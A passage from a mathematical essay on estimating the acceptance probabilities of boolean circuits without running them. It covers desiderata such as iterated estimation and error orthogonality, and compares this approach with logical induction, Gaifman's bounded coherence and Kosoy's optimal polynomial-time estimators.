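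- q ≥ p1 + p2 + p3 − 2, because C rejects only if at least one of them does, so 1 − q is at most (1 − p1) + (1 − p2) + (1 − p3).

The inequalities don't rule out any combination of p1, p2 and p3, but adding them to Π raises the centroid's estimate for each of the three circuits from 1/2 to 14/25.

For fixed values of p1, p2 and p3, q can lie anywhere in an interval of length

L = min(p1, p2, p3) − max(0, p1 + p2 + p3 − 2).

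The centroid weights every point of the four-dimensional region equally, so it weights each combination of p1, p2 and p3 in proportion to L. The interval is longest when all three probabilities are 2/3, which raises the estimates above 1/2.

The new estimate for C1 is the average of p1·L over the cube, divided by the average of L. The minimum in L is the smallest of three uniform random numbers, so it averages 1/4. If r1 = 1 − p1, and r2 and r3 are defined the same way, the maximum in L is 1 − r1 − r2 − r3 where that is positive and 0 elsewhere. Its average is the volume of a four-dimensional simplex, 1/4! = 1/24. So L averages 1/4 − 1/24 = 5/24.

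The average of p1·min(p1, p2, p3) is, by symmetry, a third of the average of the smallest number times the sum of all three. The smallest number times itself averages 2/20, times the middle one 3/20, and times the largest 4/20. These add up to 9/20, and a third of that is 3/20. The average of p1 times the maximum is 1/24 − 1/5! = 1/30, because p1 = 1 − r1. Therefore

estimate for C1 = (3/20 − 1/30) / (5/24) = (7/60) / (5/24) = 14/25.

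By symmetry, the corresponding facts about C1 OR C2 OR C3 would lower each estimate to 11/25. If someone supplies the same inequalities for many differently wired copies of C, without proofs that the copies are equal, each copy multiplies the weight of a combination by another factor of L, so the three estimates approach 2/3.

### What makes an argument irrelevant

Christiano and colleagues asked that irrelevant arguments not change an estimate, but they did not define "irrelevant". Neyman expects a formal definition to be difficult.

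An argument can be relevant to p(C1) even if it leaves every value of p(C1) possible. For example, a proof that p(C1) ≥ p(D), where D is another circuit about which we know nothing, rules out no value of p(C1) but gives a reason to raise the estimate for C1. The inequalities about the conjunction also leave every value possible. The inequality p(C1) ≥ q has exactly the same form as p(C1) ≥ p(D), and is uninformative only because C contains C1 as a part, so it would hold whatever C1 was.

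Asking whether a fact is true whatever C1 is does not give a general test of relevance either, because someone has to decide which parts of a circuit to treat as replaceable. For the running example F = (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or x4), the fact that p(F) = 3/4 follows from the wiring alone, yet no fact could be more relevant to p(F).

Relevance also depends on what else is in Π. The inequality p(C1) ≥ q is useless by itself, but if Π also contains a proof that q = 9/10, the estimate for C1 must be at least 9/10. A definition of relevance would therefore have to compare each argument with all the others. Cumulant propagation avoids this problem because a listed group of gates affects the estimate only if the update rules use its cumulant, but such lists can't express most proofs.

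### Arguments chosen to mislead

Relevant arguments can also make an estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues give the example of A + B + C, where each term is 1 or −1 and the initial estimate is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from it. They regard this as unavoidable even for an ideal reasoner.

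Someone who chooses the arguments can exploit this. For example, a crude estimator might assign 1/2 to every input it has no argument about. F accepts 12 of its 16 inputs, so p(F) = 3/4. If Π contains only the outputs for those 12 inputs, the estimate is (12 + 4 × 1/2)/16 = 7/8. If Π contains only the outputs for the 4 rejected inputs, the estimate is (12 × 1/2)/16 = 3/8. Every computation in Π is correct in both cases.

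If a circuit has n input bits, with n in the hundreds, learning its output on one input is unlikely to mislead the estimate much, since it changes the estimate by at most 1/2^n. An argument that covers a large share of the inputs, such as a proof that the circuit always accepts when x2 = 1, can mislead it more.

To find out whether more evidence limits the damage, Christiano and colleagues consider the infinite sum

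X = Σ f(x)/x^s, with s between 1/2 and 1.

Each f(x) is 1 or −1 with no visible pattern, and each argument computes one value of f. If the signs behave like independent coin tosses, the sum converges with probability 1, because its variance, Σ 1/x^(2s), is finite. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, so however many values Π contains, someone can make the estimate arbitrarily high by adding arguments for enough of the remaining positive terms.

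A debate might seem to solve this problem: one person supplies arguments for a high value, another supplies arguments for a low value, and they take turns. For signs of equal size, the two sides roughly cancel. But suppose f(x) is 2 a third of the time and −1 the rest of the time, so that it still averages 0. The k-th value of 2 occurs near x = 3k, and the k-th value of −1 near x = 3k/2. Round k of the debate therefore changes the estimate by about

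2/(3k)^s − 1/(3k/2)^s = (2 − 2^s)/(3k)^s.

This is positive for s below 1, and the changes add up to infinity. The true sum is finite, but the side arguing for a high value wins because each of its arguments has a larger effect.

Proved bounds don't help either. With s = 2/3 and signs of equal size again, we can replace any partial sum below −1 by −1 and any above 1 by 1. The limit of these clipped sums must lie between −1 and 1. (Christiano and colleagues use the upper limit, which exists even without a proof of convergence.) Someone can supply about 150,000 well-chosen terms that add up to less than −100. The variance of the whole unclipped sum is only about 3.6, so the other terms are very unlikely to make up the difference, and a sensible estimate is close to −1. An opponent can then supply positive terms until the total exceeds 100, which moves the estimate close to 1, and the two can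 continue like this forever.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that a robust estimate must take into account how someone selected the arguments. If we know that the person supplying F's accepted inputs checked all sixteen inputs and left out the rejected ones, we can infer that F rejects the missing four, and the estimate becomes exactly 3/4. This inference uses evidence about the person, but Π contains only arguments about F, so the estimator would need more information.

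In 2024, Christiano and colleagues left open whether an estimator should detect when arguments have been selectively chosen or accept whatever arguments it receives. In the second case, they would like a separate measure of an argument's quality, such as one that lowers the argument's score for every computation it presents. This penalty would help people searching for arguments to prefer a short explanation to a long list of favourable cases, but bad arguments could still mislead the estimator.

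### Estimating a later estimate

Someone who selects arguments knows which way they will move the estimate. The main proposal of Christiano and colleagues in 2024 is that the estimator itself should not be able to predict its own errors, including the direction in which further arguments will move its estimate.

The idea comes from ordinary probability. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* describes a coin whose probability of heads, p, someone drew uniformly between 0 and 1. An observer who doesn't know p assigns 1/2 to heads, and one who knows p assigns p. Before learning p, the first observer should expect their later estimate to be 1/2 on average, since that is the average of p. If they expected it to be higher, they would already have a reason to raise their present estimate. The law of iterated expectations states this in general:

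E[E[Y | H] | H′] = E[Y | H′],

where H contains all the information in H′ and possibly more.

*Iterated estimation* is the corresponding property of an estimator. For every quantity Y and all sets of arguments Π′ ⊆ Π, it requires

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner expression, G(Y | Π), is also a quantity to estimate, the output of running G on Y and Π. The estimator must therefore accept programs with numerical outputs as well as boolean circuits.

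Christiano and colleagues illustrate the property with the sum Y of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Without any calculations, 4.5 is a reasonable estimate for each digit, so the estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Let π101 be a proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, which follows from 10.049875² < 101 < 10.049876². Given π101, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 is 4, so adding π102 brings the estimate back to 90. Given proofs of all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

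A less precise argument can have a larger effect. The bounds 10.049875² < 101 < 10.049879² leave 5, 6, 7 and 8 as possible values for the sixth decimal digit of √101. Their average is 6.5, so the estimate of Y should rise to 92.

Iterated estimation requires that

G(G(Y | π101, π102) | π101) = 90.5,

although the inner estimate is actually 90. The outer estimator has π101 as an argument but not π102. The text of π102 appears inside the expression it is estimating, so it could carry out the calculation and return 90. The property forbids this.

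This blindness need not be a defect, although Neyman mentions it as a reason to doubt the comparison with conditional expectation. A deductive estimator always ignores whatever its arguments don't include, even about the circuit it is estimating. Here, π102 is part of the quantity to be estimated, but nobody has supplied it as an argument. If the outer estimator did use it, it would estimate Y at 90.5 and its own next estimate of Y at 90, so it would predict a correction that it had failed to make.

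### Errors that other estimates could reveal

An estimator might be right about its average error and still overlook a pattern in its errors. *Error orthogonality* rules this out. For all quantities X and Y and all subsets Π1 and Π2 of Π, it requires

G((Y − G(Y | Π))·G(X | Π1) | Π2) = 0.

The first factor is the error in estimating Y from Π. The second is an estimate of some other quantity from part of the same information. If the estimate of their product were not zero, we would expect to improve the estimate of Y by adding a multiple of the second factor.

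Let X be the sixth digit of √101, and suppose that Π and Π1 both consist of π101 and Π2 is empty. The outer estimator leaves X uncertain, but the inner estimate of Y already takes X into account, so there is no reason to expect its error to be related to X. The estimate of the product is therefore 0.

If Π is empty instead, the inner estimate of Y is 90 whatever X is, but Y tends to be higher when X is higher. The estimate of the product is therefore 8.25, the variance of a random digit, and adding X − 4.5 to the estimate of Y improves it. This does not violate error orthogonality, which applies only if Π contains π101. The same restriction applies when π101 is in Π2. If Π and Π1 are empty but Π2 contains π101, the outer estimate of Y is 0.5 higher than the inner estimate of 90, so the estimate of the product is 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25.

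A further property, *pulling out known factors*, covers estimates that the outer estimator has enough information to reproduce. For Π′ ⊆ Π, it requires

G(G(X | Π′)·Y | Π) = G(X | Π′)·G(Y | Π).

For example, G(X | π101) is 5, so the estimate of G(X | π101)·Y given π101 and π102 should be 5 × 90 = 450. When Y = 1, the property requires an estimator to return its own earlier estimates exactly. This requirement is strange because the estimator need not even return 4 for 2·2 until it is given the calculation.

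All three properties concern G's estimates of its own output, so they are easy to satisfy in an uninformative way. Given an expression of the form G(Y | Π), G could check that Π contains its present arguments Π′ and return G(Y | Π′). It would then satisfy iterated estimation even if its other estimates made no sense. Without a rule like this, an extension of G_lin to programs would fail iterated estimation, since G_lin gives 0 to anything that appears in no proof, including its own later estimates.

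Christiano and colleagues want iterated estimation to follow from the estimator's general method rather than from a special rule. They compare this with a proof checker, which should check proofs about its own behaviour by the same rules as any other proofs. Nobody has determined whether one can always add such a special rule to an estimator that satisfies linearity and respect for proofs without losing either property.

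The self-reference also makes the properties hard to use in designing an estimator. Even the simplest equation they imply contains G's own code, so the properties do not specify what G should return for a small circuit like F.

### Accuracy over a distribution

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer estimator with an ordinary average. Choose a probability distribution D over quantities Y, and let Z be a predictor, meaning a number one can calculate quickly from the definition of Y. An estimator f is *accurate with respect to Z* if

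E_D[(Y − f(Y))·Z] = 0.

When Z = 1, this requires f to be right on average, which is the counterpart of iterated estimation. When Z = f(Y), it requires the error to be uncorrelated with the estimate. The paper calls this self-accuracy, and it is the counterpart of error orthogonality.

Suppose Y = 2a + 3b, where D draws a and b independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator f = 3b has an error of 2a. Because a averages 0 and is independent of b, f is right on average and self-accurate. But f isn't accurate with respect to a, since the average of 2a·a is 2, not 0. Adding 2a to f would remove the error.

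In general, f is accurate with respect to Z exactly when adding a multiple of Z to f can't reduce f's average squared error. Least-squares regression therefore gives an estimator that is self-accurate and accurate with respect to every feature it uses. The regression estimate for 3CNFs, where D picked the signs of the literals at random, was an example.

Accuracy also restricts how an estimator may respond to further arguments. Each argument is now a program that calculates something from Y. If some set of arguments makes G accurate with respect to Z, G must remain accurate with respect to Z after receiving any further arguments. Regression meets this requirement by refitting all the weights whenever an argument is added, but it needs the covariances between the features.

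### Two barriers to accuracy

One test problem was the average product of n jointly Gaussian variables. In this problem, finding the covariance of two features means counting the pairings they share. The proof that this counting is #P-hard turns a 3CNF formula into two features.

For F, the construction uses 24 Gaussian variables, four for each of its six literals. Each group of four has two relevant pairings, which represent the values 0 and 1. The first feature contains the 16 pairings of all 24 variables that give each variable of F the same value wherever it appears. The second contains the 7 × 7 = 49 pairings that satisfy both clauses, even if a variable of F has different values in the two clauses. The two features share 12 pairings, one for each input that F accepts.

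If u and v are the regression weights, accuracy with respect to the two features requires

16u + 12v = 16,

12u + 49v = 49.

The solution is u ≈ 0.306 and v = 0.925. Substituting these weights into the first equation recovers the 12, so finding them is as hard as counting.

Estimating the covariances by averaging over randomly drawn problems is impractical because a reliable average may take exponentially many draws. For example, the square of a product of n independent standard Gaussian variables has mean 1 but variance 3^n − 1. Sampling pairings works better, but the proved bound on its running time grows as N⁴ when two features have N pairings each and share all but one.

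Christiano and colleagues believe that ridge regression, which penalises large weights, would be approximately accurate with respect to each feature in polynomial time, but not necessarily self-accurate. They don't want to give up self-accuracy, because their definition of approximate accuracy allows larger errors for larger estimates. Without self-accuracy, an estimator could satisfy that definition by adding a lot of random noise.

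With the permanent of a matrix, the problem is negative estimates, and it already appears at size 2 × 2. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, and the three estimates based on presumed independence are:

- R = ½(a + b)(c + d), from the row sums,
- K = ½(a + c)(b + d), from the column sums,
- W = ⅛(a + b + c + d)², from the whole matrix.

If D draws the entries independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, regression combines R, K and W into R + K − W + ½, which is accurate with respect to 1, R, K, W and itself. The relevance of W again depends on the other arguments. Adding a multiple of W to R alone does not improve the estimate, but once K is also available, W receives a weight of −1, which corrects for what R and K have in common.

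Because of this negative weight, the combined estimate can be negative for a matrix without negative entries. Christiano and colleagues would like an argument that prevents this. Returning a fixed non-negative constant for all such matrices, perhaps one chosen to preserve accuracy, would avoid negative estimates but ignore R, K and W in the cases where they are needed.

They find RK/W more natural. It multiplies W by R/W to account for the entries having to come from different rows, and by K/W to account for different columns. It avoids the negative estimates but is wrong on average. Over the sixteen 2 × 2 matrices of 0s and 1s, it averages 0.41 (counting it as 0 for the all-zero matrix, where it is undefined), while the permanent averages 0.5.

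Christiano and colleagues take this as evidence against accuracy, which suits additive corrections but not multiplicative ones. The low average could equally be evidence against RK/W. They mention a refinement that replaces W with an estimate based only on sets of different entries. On the same sixteen matrices, this raises the average to 0.47, again counting undefined cases as 0. The Gaussian problem is also limited evidence, because the hardness proof covers only exact weights and approximate accuracy remains an open question.

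Because of these barriers and the arbitrary choice of distribution, Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy can't replace iterated estimation and error orthogonality. They still think that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable, but they have not found a satisfactory way to formalize this. They consider it plausible that some further property, together with linearity and respect for proofs, would rule out all unreasonable estimators.

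The 2024 paper turns at the end to activation modelling, which means fitting a probability distribution to the values inside a neural network. An explanation would then be a model optimised both for consistency between layers and for success in explaining the network's behaviour. The Alignment Research Center describes activation modelling and heuristic estimation as different perspectives on the same approach. The change of perspective leaves open what makes an explanation good, and the optimisation needs a measure of that.

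## How this compares with other accounts of logical uncertainty

Deductive estimation is one of several accounts of what someone should believe about a computation they have not carried out. We can compare these accounts by the probability each assigns to circuit C outputting 1 on input x before anyone has run C on x.

For a deductive estimator, the answer is G(C[x] | Π), where C[x] is the circuit with every input bit fixed. This estimate can differ from C's output on x even when C is very easy to run. The running example F = (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or x4) outputs 1 on 1001, but the linear-programming estimator G_lin gives 1/2 for that input if Π contains only proofs that p(F) = 3/4 and p(F[x2 = 1]) = 1. Evaluating F's six gates would show that the output is 1, but Π does not contain that calculation.

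The estimate of 1/2 makes sense as the belief of someone who knows the two proofs and nothing else about F. This person can work out that F accepts half of the inputs with x2 = 0, but not which half. This reading fails when G_lin's estimates fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because a degree of belief must lie within it.

### Probability without omniscience

Ordinary probability theory requires anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be equally certain of every other provable fact, so the only answer it permits is C's actual output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes this argument about a digit of π and traces recognition of the problem to I. J. Good in 1950.

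*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) begins with Leonard Savage's example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory of personal probability, they would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

The usual defence of the theory is that anyone who violates it will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose. Suppose C outputs 0 on x, and someone who hasn't run C pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it outputs 1. The buyer is certain to lose, but a bookmaker can exploit them deliberately only by knowing a logical fact that they don't. Hacking responded by counting an outcome as possible for someone until their own reasoning has ruled it out. In this sense, both outputs are possible for the buyer, who hasn't run C, so paying 50 cents is not irrational.

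In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman developed a similar remedy. He required probabilities to be coherent only over a limited set of sentences, and only with respect to deductions the reasoner can make within that set. Limiting the sentences alone would not be enough. If all deductions counted, the sentence "C outputs 1 on x" would still need a probability of 0 or 1, even if it were the only sentence in the set.

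Consider a set of three sentences about F on 1001: the left clause holds, the right clause holds, and F outputs 1. The reasoner knows that the third is true exactly when the first two are both true, but has checked neither clause. If they give each clause a probability of 7/8, the probability that F outputs 1 must be between 7/8 + 7/8 − 1 = 3/4 and 7/8. Presuming independence would give 49/64, which is within this range. Once they notice that x1 = 1 satisfies the left clause, they must give that clause probability 1 and give "F outputs 1" the same probability as the right clause. Once they also notice that x4 = 1 satisfies the right clause, they must give both the right clause and "F outputs 1" probability 1.

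This resembles the bounded estimator that applies linearity only where someone has supplied a proof of it. Both keep every probability between 0 and 1, and both leave sentences outside the list unchanged. Neither gives a reason for the clauses to start at 7/8 rather than at 1/10, which would be just as coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about all proposals that enforce an implication only after it is proved, since these provide no guidance on what to believe before then.

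### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Logical induction, developed by Garrabrant and colleagues, constrains what a reasoner should believe about a sentence before it is proved or disproved. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and must buy or sell any number of shares at those prices.

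A deductive process produces theorems slowly. For example, by day n it might have produced every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A trader is an algorithm that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day. The trader is efficient if its calculation on day n takes time polynomial in n.

A trader has a net worth on day n under each assignment of truth values to sentences that obeys the rules for AND, OR and NOT and makes every theorem proved so far true. The trader exploits the market if these net worths, over all days and all such assignments, never fall below some fixed number but have no upper limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

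Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, which is the most it ever risks. From day 10 every share is worth $1, so the trader's net worth is 50 cents for each day of trading, or $500 on day 1,000. These prices fail the criterion because the trader's net worth grows without limit while its risk does not.

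A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody has settled. If "C outputs 0 on x" costs 30 cents and "C outputs 1 on x" costs 50 cents, one share of each costs 80 cents. Once there is a proof that C outputs one or the other, the pair is worth $1 under every remaining assignment, even if nobody has run C. If such bargains kept appearing, a trader could exploit the market by taking them, so the prices must eventually become approximately coherent.

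The amounts a trader buys must vary continuously with the prices. Without this rule, traders could exploit any price for a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. They would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must make no trade at some price in between.

### What logical induction guarantees

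Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm meets the logical induction criterion for any deductive process. They derived many properties from the criterion alone. The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy it low and sell it high. In the limit, the prices form a coherent probability distribution that gives every theorem probability 1.

The more important results concern what happens before a proof appears, since reaching the right answer afterward is not difficult. If an efficient procedure writes down a sequence of theorems, one a day, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof is so long that the deductive process will not reach it until much later. Otherwise, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying a share whenever the price was too low and waiting for the proof.

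Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all its inputs. For each input n, one can prove the claim by running the program. The price of the nth claim on day n therefore approaches $1 as n grows, even though the run on input n would finish much later. The general claim, that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, need not approach $1. Gaifman also asked that belief in a general statement approach certainty as the reasoner sees more of its instances, but no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit.

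When a sequence of sentences has no pattern to learn, the prices approach the frequency of true sentences. Suppose a fraction p of the sentences in an efficiently generated sequence are true, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence with a different frequency. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p as n grows. If digits very far out in π are unpredictable in this sense, the claim that such a digit is 7 gets a probability of about 10%.

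These results imply that a logical inductor behaves very differently from a deductive estimator on circuits. Suppose an efficient procedure writes down a circuit C_n and an input x_n each day. C_n can have only polynomially many gates, so a trader has time to run it. The trader can buy "C_n outputs 1 on x_n" if the output is 1 and the price is too low, or sell it if the output is 0 and the price is too high. The price must therefore approach the actual output. G_lin, however, can keep assigning 1/2 to such sentences forever if nobody supplies it with the computations of C_n on x_n.

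A logical inductor remains uncertain in the long run only about computations too long for efficient traders. For example, a short rule might specify a circuit with 2^n gates, which nobody could run in time polynomial in n. If half of these circuits output 1 and no efficient method can identify which, the price of the claim that a given circuit outputs 1 approaches 50 cents. The same could happen with a claim about an ordinary circuit's acceptance probability, such as the claim that it accepts more than half of its inputs.

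The theorems also cover the expected values of unknown quantities, including p(C). These expectations become linear in the limit, and they respect efficiently generated sequences of proofs. This does not conflict with Neyman's theorem about efficient estimators that stay between 0 and 1, because the errors in a logical inductor's expectations vanish only over time, and the known algorithm is very slow.

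Logical inductors also have a version of iterated estimation, the property that today's estimate of a later estimate should equal today's estimate. Garrabrant and colleagues call one such theorem "No Expected Net Update". If the price of a sentence kept differing from the market's expectation of a later price, a trader could profit by trading one against the other. This justifies the property without a special rule for self-reference, as Christiano and colleagues wanted. But the later estimate in logical induction comes from more time to compute, while in their version it comes from a larger set of arguments, so a proof of one version does not carry over to the other.

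### The cost of the algorithm

The algorithm lists every pair consisting of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs each of the first n programs for at most the number of steps its polynomial allows, and reads the output as a trade. The list includes every efficient trader.

The algorithm combines the traders into a single firm. It runs a copy of the kth trader with each possible budget of b dollars, reducing the trades where necessary so that the copy can't lose more than b. It then multiplies that copy's trades by 2^(−k−b). The firm can therefore lose at most

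Σ b·2^(−k−b) = $2,

where the sum runs over all k and b from 1 upwards. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because some copy has a large enough budget and always keeps the same share of the firm. The last step is to find prices at which the firm makes almost no money under any assignment of truth values. Continuity guarantees that such prices exist. The algorithm makes the permitted gains small enough that they never add up to an unlimited profit.

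Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries out prices. Whatever the order, to enforce the traders' budgets the algorithm has to consider every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems proved so far, and the number of assignments can grow exponentially with the number of sentences. They describe the method as theoretically interesting but impractical.

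There is also no general way to know how long to wait for a good price. Suppose a computable function gave, for every sentence and every threshold below $1, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above the threshold if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether a given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a threshold and a later day on which the price is not above it. One search would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem converges to a value below $1. But no algorithm can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems.

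This argument depends on sentences that have neither a proof nor a disproof. Anyone can settle "C outputs 1 on x" by running C on x, so the argument does not rule out a computable waiting time for circuit sentences alone.

The criterion still doesn't constrain any particular price. A logical inductor remains a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days, because those days can change a trader's gains by only a finite amount. A market could price "F outputs 1 on 1001" at 0 for the first billion days and still meet the criterion.

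### The best estimate that polynomial time allows

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) also starts from a reasoner with limited computing power. Such a reasoner is uncertain about the answer to a problem that is too hard to solve exactly, so the answer should have an expected value. Kosoy defines this value using average-case complexity (the study of how well algorithms do on problems drawn at random from some distribution) instead of a market or proofs.

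Let D be a distribution of problems, f the correct answer to a problem and P an efficient estimator's answer. P is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has a noticeably smaller average squared error over D. Let a test S be any bounded number efficiently computable from the problem. If P is optimal, then E_D[(P − f)·S] must be 0 for every S, as in regression, because otherwise adding a multiple of S to P would reduce the squared error.

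Conversely, suppose that E_D[(P − f)·S] = 0 for every efficient test, and let Q be a rival estimator. P − Q is itself an efficient test, which gives

E_D[(Q − f)²] = E_D[(P − f)²] + E_D[(P − Q)²].

Q therefore can't do better than P, and it does equally well only if the two almost always agree. In practice, all these equations hold only to within a small margin, but an estimator is still optimal exactly when its errors are uncorrelated with every efficient test.

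Christiano and colleagues required much the same thing, accuracy with respect to a predictor Z, but only for predictors supplied as arguments. An optimal estimator must pass every efficient test, including those nobody has thought of.

We can see the effect by choosing a formula at random from F's family, which has the same variables as F but random signs, and an input at random. The correct answer f is the formula's output on that input. An estimator that always answers 49/64, the family average, is right on average. Now let S be 1 if the left clause holds and 0 if it fails. The left clause holds with probability 7/8, and the formula then outputs 1 with probability 7/8, so

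E[(49/64 − f)·S] = 7/8 × (49/64 − 7/8) = −49/512.

The estimate is too low when the left clause holds. The best correction based on this test gives 7/8 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails. Correcting for the right clause in the same way then gives the formula's exact output. Both tests take only a few gates, so an optimal estimator must pass them. More generally, the optimal estimate of whether C outputs 1 on x is C's output, because running C is efficient and leaves no error.

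Optimal estimators easily satisfy several properties that are hard to combine in a deductive estimator. If two estimators are optimal for f1 and f2 over the same distribution, the errors of their sum are uncorrelated with every test, so the sum is optimal for f1 + f2. If the correct answer lies between 0 and 1, replacing estimates below 0 with 0 and those above 1 with 1 never increases the squared error. These properties don't contradict Neyman's theorem, because they hold only approximately and on average over D. Kosoy reports many such parallels with classical probability theory, along with theorems about when optimal estimators exist.

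As an account of acceptance probabilities, though, this one gains little from using a circuit's structure. Sampling N inputs estimates p(C) with an average squared error of at most 1/(4N), so if randomised estimators are allowed, no other method can improve on sampling by more than that. With 26,500 samples, the possible improvement is less than 0.00001. One reason for wanting deductive estimates was to distinguish 1/2^256 from 1/2^512, but that difference has practically no effect on the squared error.

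Structure matters more for questions that sampling can't answer, such as whether a 3CNF formula has an even number of satisfying inputs. If some variable never appears in the formula, flipping it pairs up the satisfying inputs, so their number must be even. Checking for a missing variable is efficient, so if D produces such formulas often enough, an optimal estimator must be nearly certain that the number is even whenever a variable is missing, while a deductive estimator would need someone to point this out.

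### Different kinds of evidence

If a circuit outputs 1 on each of a thousand random inputs, a deductive estimator corrects only its estimates for those inputs. In a logical induction market, some traders will bet that the next output is also 1. If similar bets have made money on earlier circuits, the prices will come to reflect them, so the record of past guesses counts as evidence even about an input that nobody has tried.

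Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy's response to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had good reason to trust new ones he couldn't prove, even without knowing how Ramanujan had found them. An estimator that accepts only arguments about the circuit in question can't rely on a track record in this way and would need an argument based on what Ramanujan had noticed.

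The accounts also differ in how far the evidence determines the probabilities. Under Gaifman's remedy, the reasoner's deductions exclude some combinations of probabilities but usually allow many others. With optimal estimators, the distribution D determines the weight of each test, and two people who choose different distributions can reach different answers for the same circuit. In logical induction, the order in which the algorithm lists the traders affects the prices on any given day. Presumed independence gives a definite number only after someone has chosen which quantities to treat as independent.

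MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, accepts some of this freedom as unavoidable. He uses probability and the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproven mathematical statements, and also considers markets whose traders have limited computing power. He relates the model to Doron Zeilberger's "semi-rigorous proofs", which would establish a result only with a stated probability, and comments that such proofs would be inherently subjective. This seems right for a probability that one person announces, but a deductive estimator makes part of the judgement public, because anyone can inspect Π and add to it.

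None of the guarantees ensures an accurate answer about one particular circuit. Logical induction's guarantees concern infinite sequences of sentences, and even there they can be weaker than they first appear. Garrabrant and colleagues describe groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where one unpredictable digit of π makes a whole group true or false. A probability of 50% is reasonable for every sentence, but after a group of a billion true ones, the great majority of the sentences given 50% so far are true. The theorem ensures only that the proportion of true sentences among them comes back close to 50% infinitely often.

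An optimal estimator's guarantee is an average over D, so the estimator can be completely wrong about a circuit that D rarely produces. The guarantee is also asymptotic, since "polynomial time" describes how the work grows as problems get larger. Linearity and respect for proofs, by contrast, apply exactly to each circuit and each Π, and G_lin satisfies them on F without any period of learning. But these properties only require estimates to be consistent, not accurate.

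### Searching for arguments and weighing them

An obvious objection to calling a deductive estimator a model of a bounded reasoner is that it seems to model someone who doesn't think. If nobody has supplied the calculation, it answers 1/2 when asked whether F accepts 1001, while a person who had to bet on the answer would spend a few seconds working it out. Logical inductors and optimal estimators both avoid this mistake in the long run, because their definitions compare them with every efficient competitor.

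Neyman, like Christiano and colleagues, replies that finding arguments is a separate problem from weighing them, just as finding a proof is separate from checking it. We can build a more complete reasoner by adding a procedure that searches for arguments for a limited time and passes them to the estimator. If the search begins by running small circuits, it will supply a proof that F outputs 1 on 1001, and respect for proofs then requires the estimate to be 1.

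It can even be an advantage that the estimator doesn't run easy computations, because a reasoner deciding whether to run C needs a sensible belief about its output beforehand. In Savage's bet, suppose a correct guess of C's output on x wins $1. A reasoner who assigns probability 1/2 to each output expects to win 50 cents by guessing and $1 by running C first, so the run is worth up to 50 cents. If the reasoner instead assigns probability 0.9 to an output of 1, the run is worth at most 10 cents. An estimator that always ran C first could not supply either of these prior beliefs.

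The decision is harder for arguments other than complete runs, because the reasoner has to judge how much an argument is likely to change the estimate before anyone has found it. An argument that will move the estimate by 0.4 up or down is worth much more than one that will move it by 0.01. Iterated estimation requires only that the average change be 0, and none of the other properties proposed so far requires good estimates of the size of the change. Logical induction has the same gap. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not "think about what to think about" and leave the efficient use of computing time as an open problem.

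Separating the two tasks also loses some evidence, such as cryptographers' failure to find exploitable structure in SHA-256. A failed search is a fact about the people searching, not a deductive argument, so it can't go into Π. Given the same arguments, the estimate is the same whether experts have studied the function for decades or nobody has. A real reasoner would be more confident in the first case. A trader in a logical induction market could use this kind of evidence, for example by betting that patterns that a long search has failed to find do not exist.

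So the reply answers the complaint about easy computations, but a complete bounded reasoner needs, besides a search procedure and a deductive estimator, an inductive part that learns from past searches and estimates.

Logical induction could in principle supply that part. Any efficient search procedure combined with an efficient estimator can serve as a trader, buying when its estimate is above the price and selling when it is below. No such trader can exploit the market in the long run, so the prices come to reflect whatever it can reliably detect. However, the prices balance the bets of a huge number of programs, most of them unrelated to the circuit. They would give us a probability that C outputs 1 on x, but not an account of which features of C make that output likely. The search procedure has to find that account, and it can succeed only if C has one short enough to find.

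## Whether surprising circuits always have short explanations

Checking all 2^n inputs settles any circuit's acceptance probability, but that argument is too long to use. If a circuit has a surprising acceptance probability and no shorter argument explains it, even a perfect deductive estimator will have no usable argument to find.

### A reason for every coincidence

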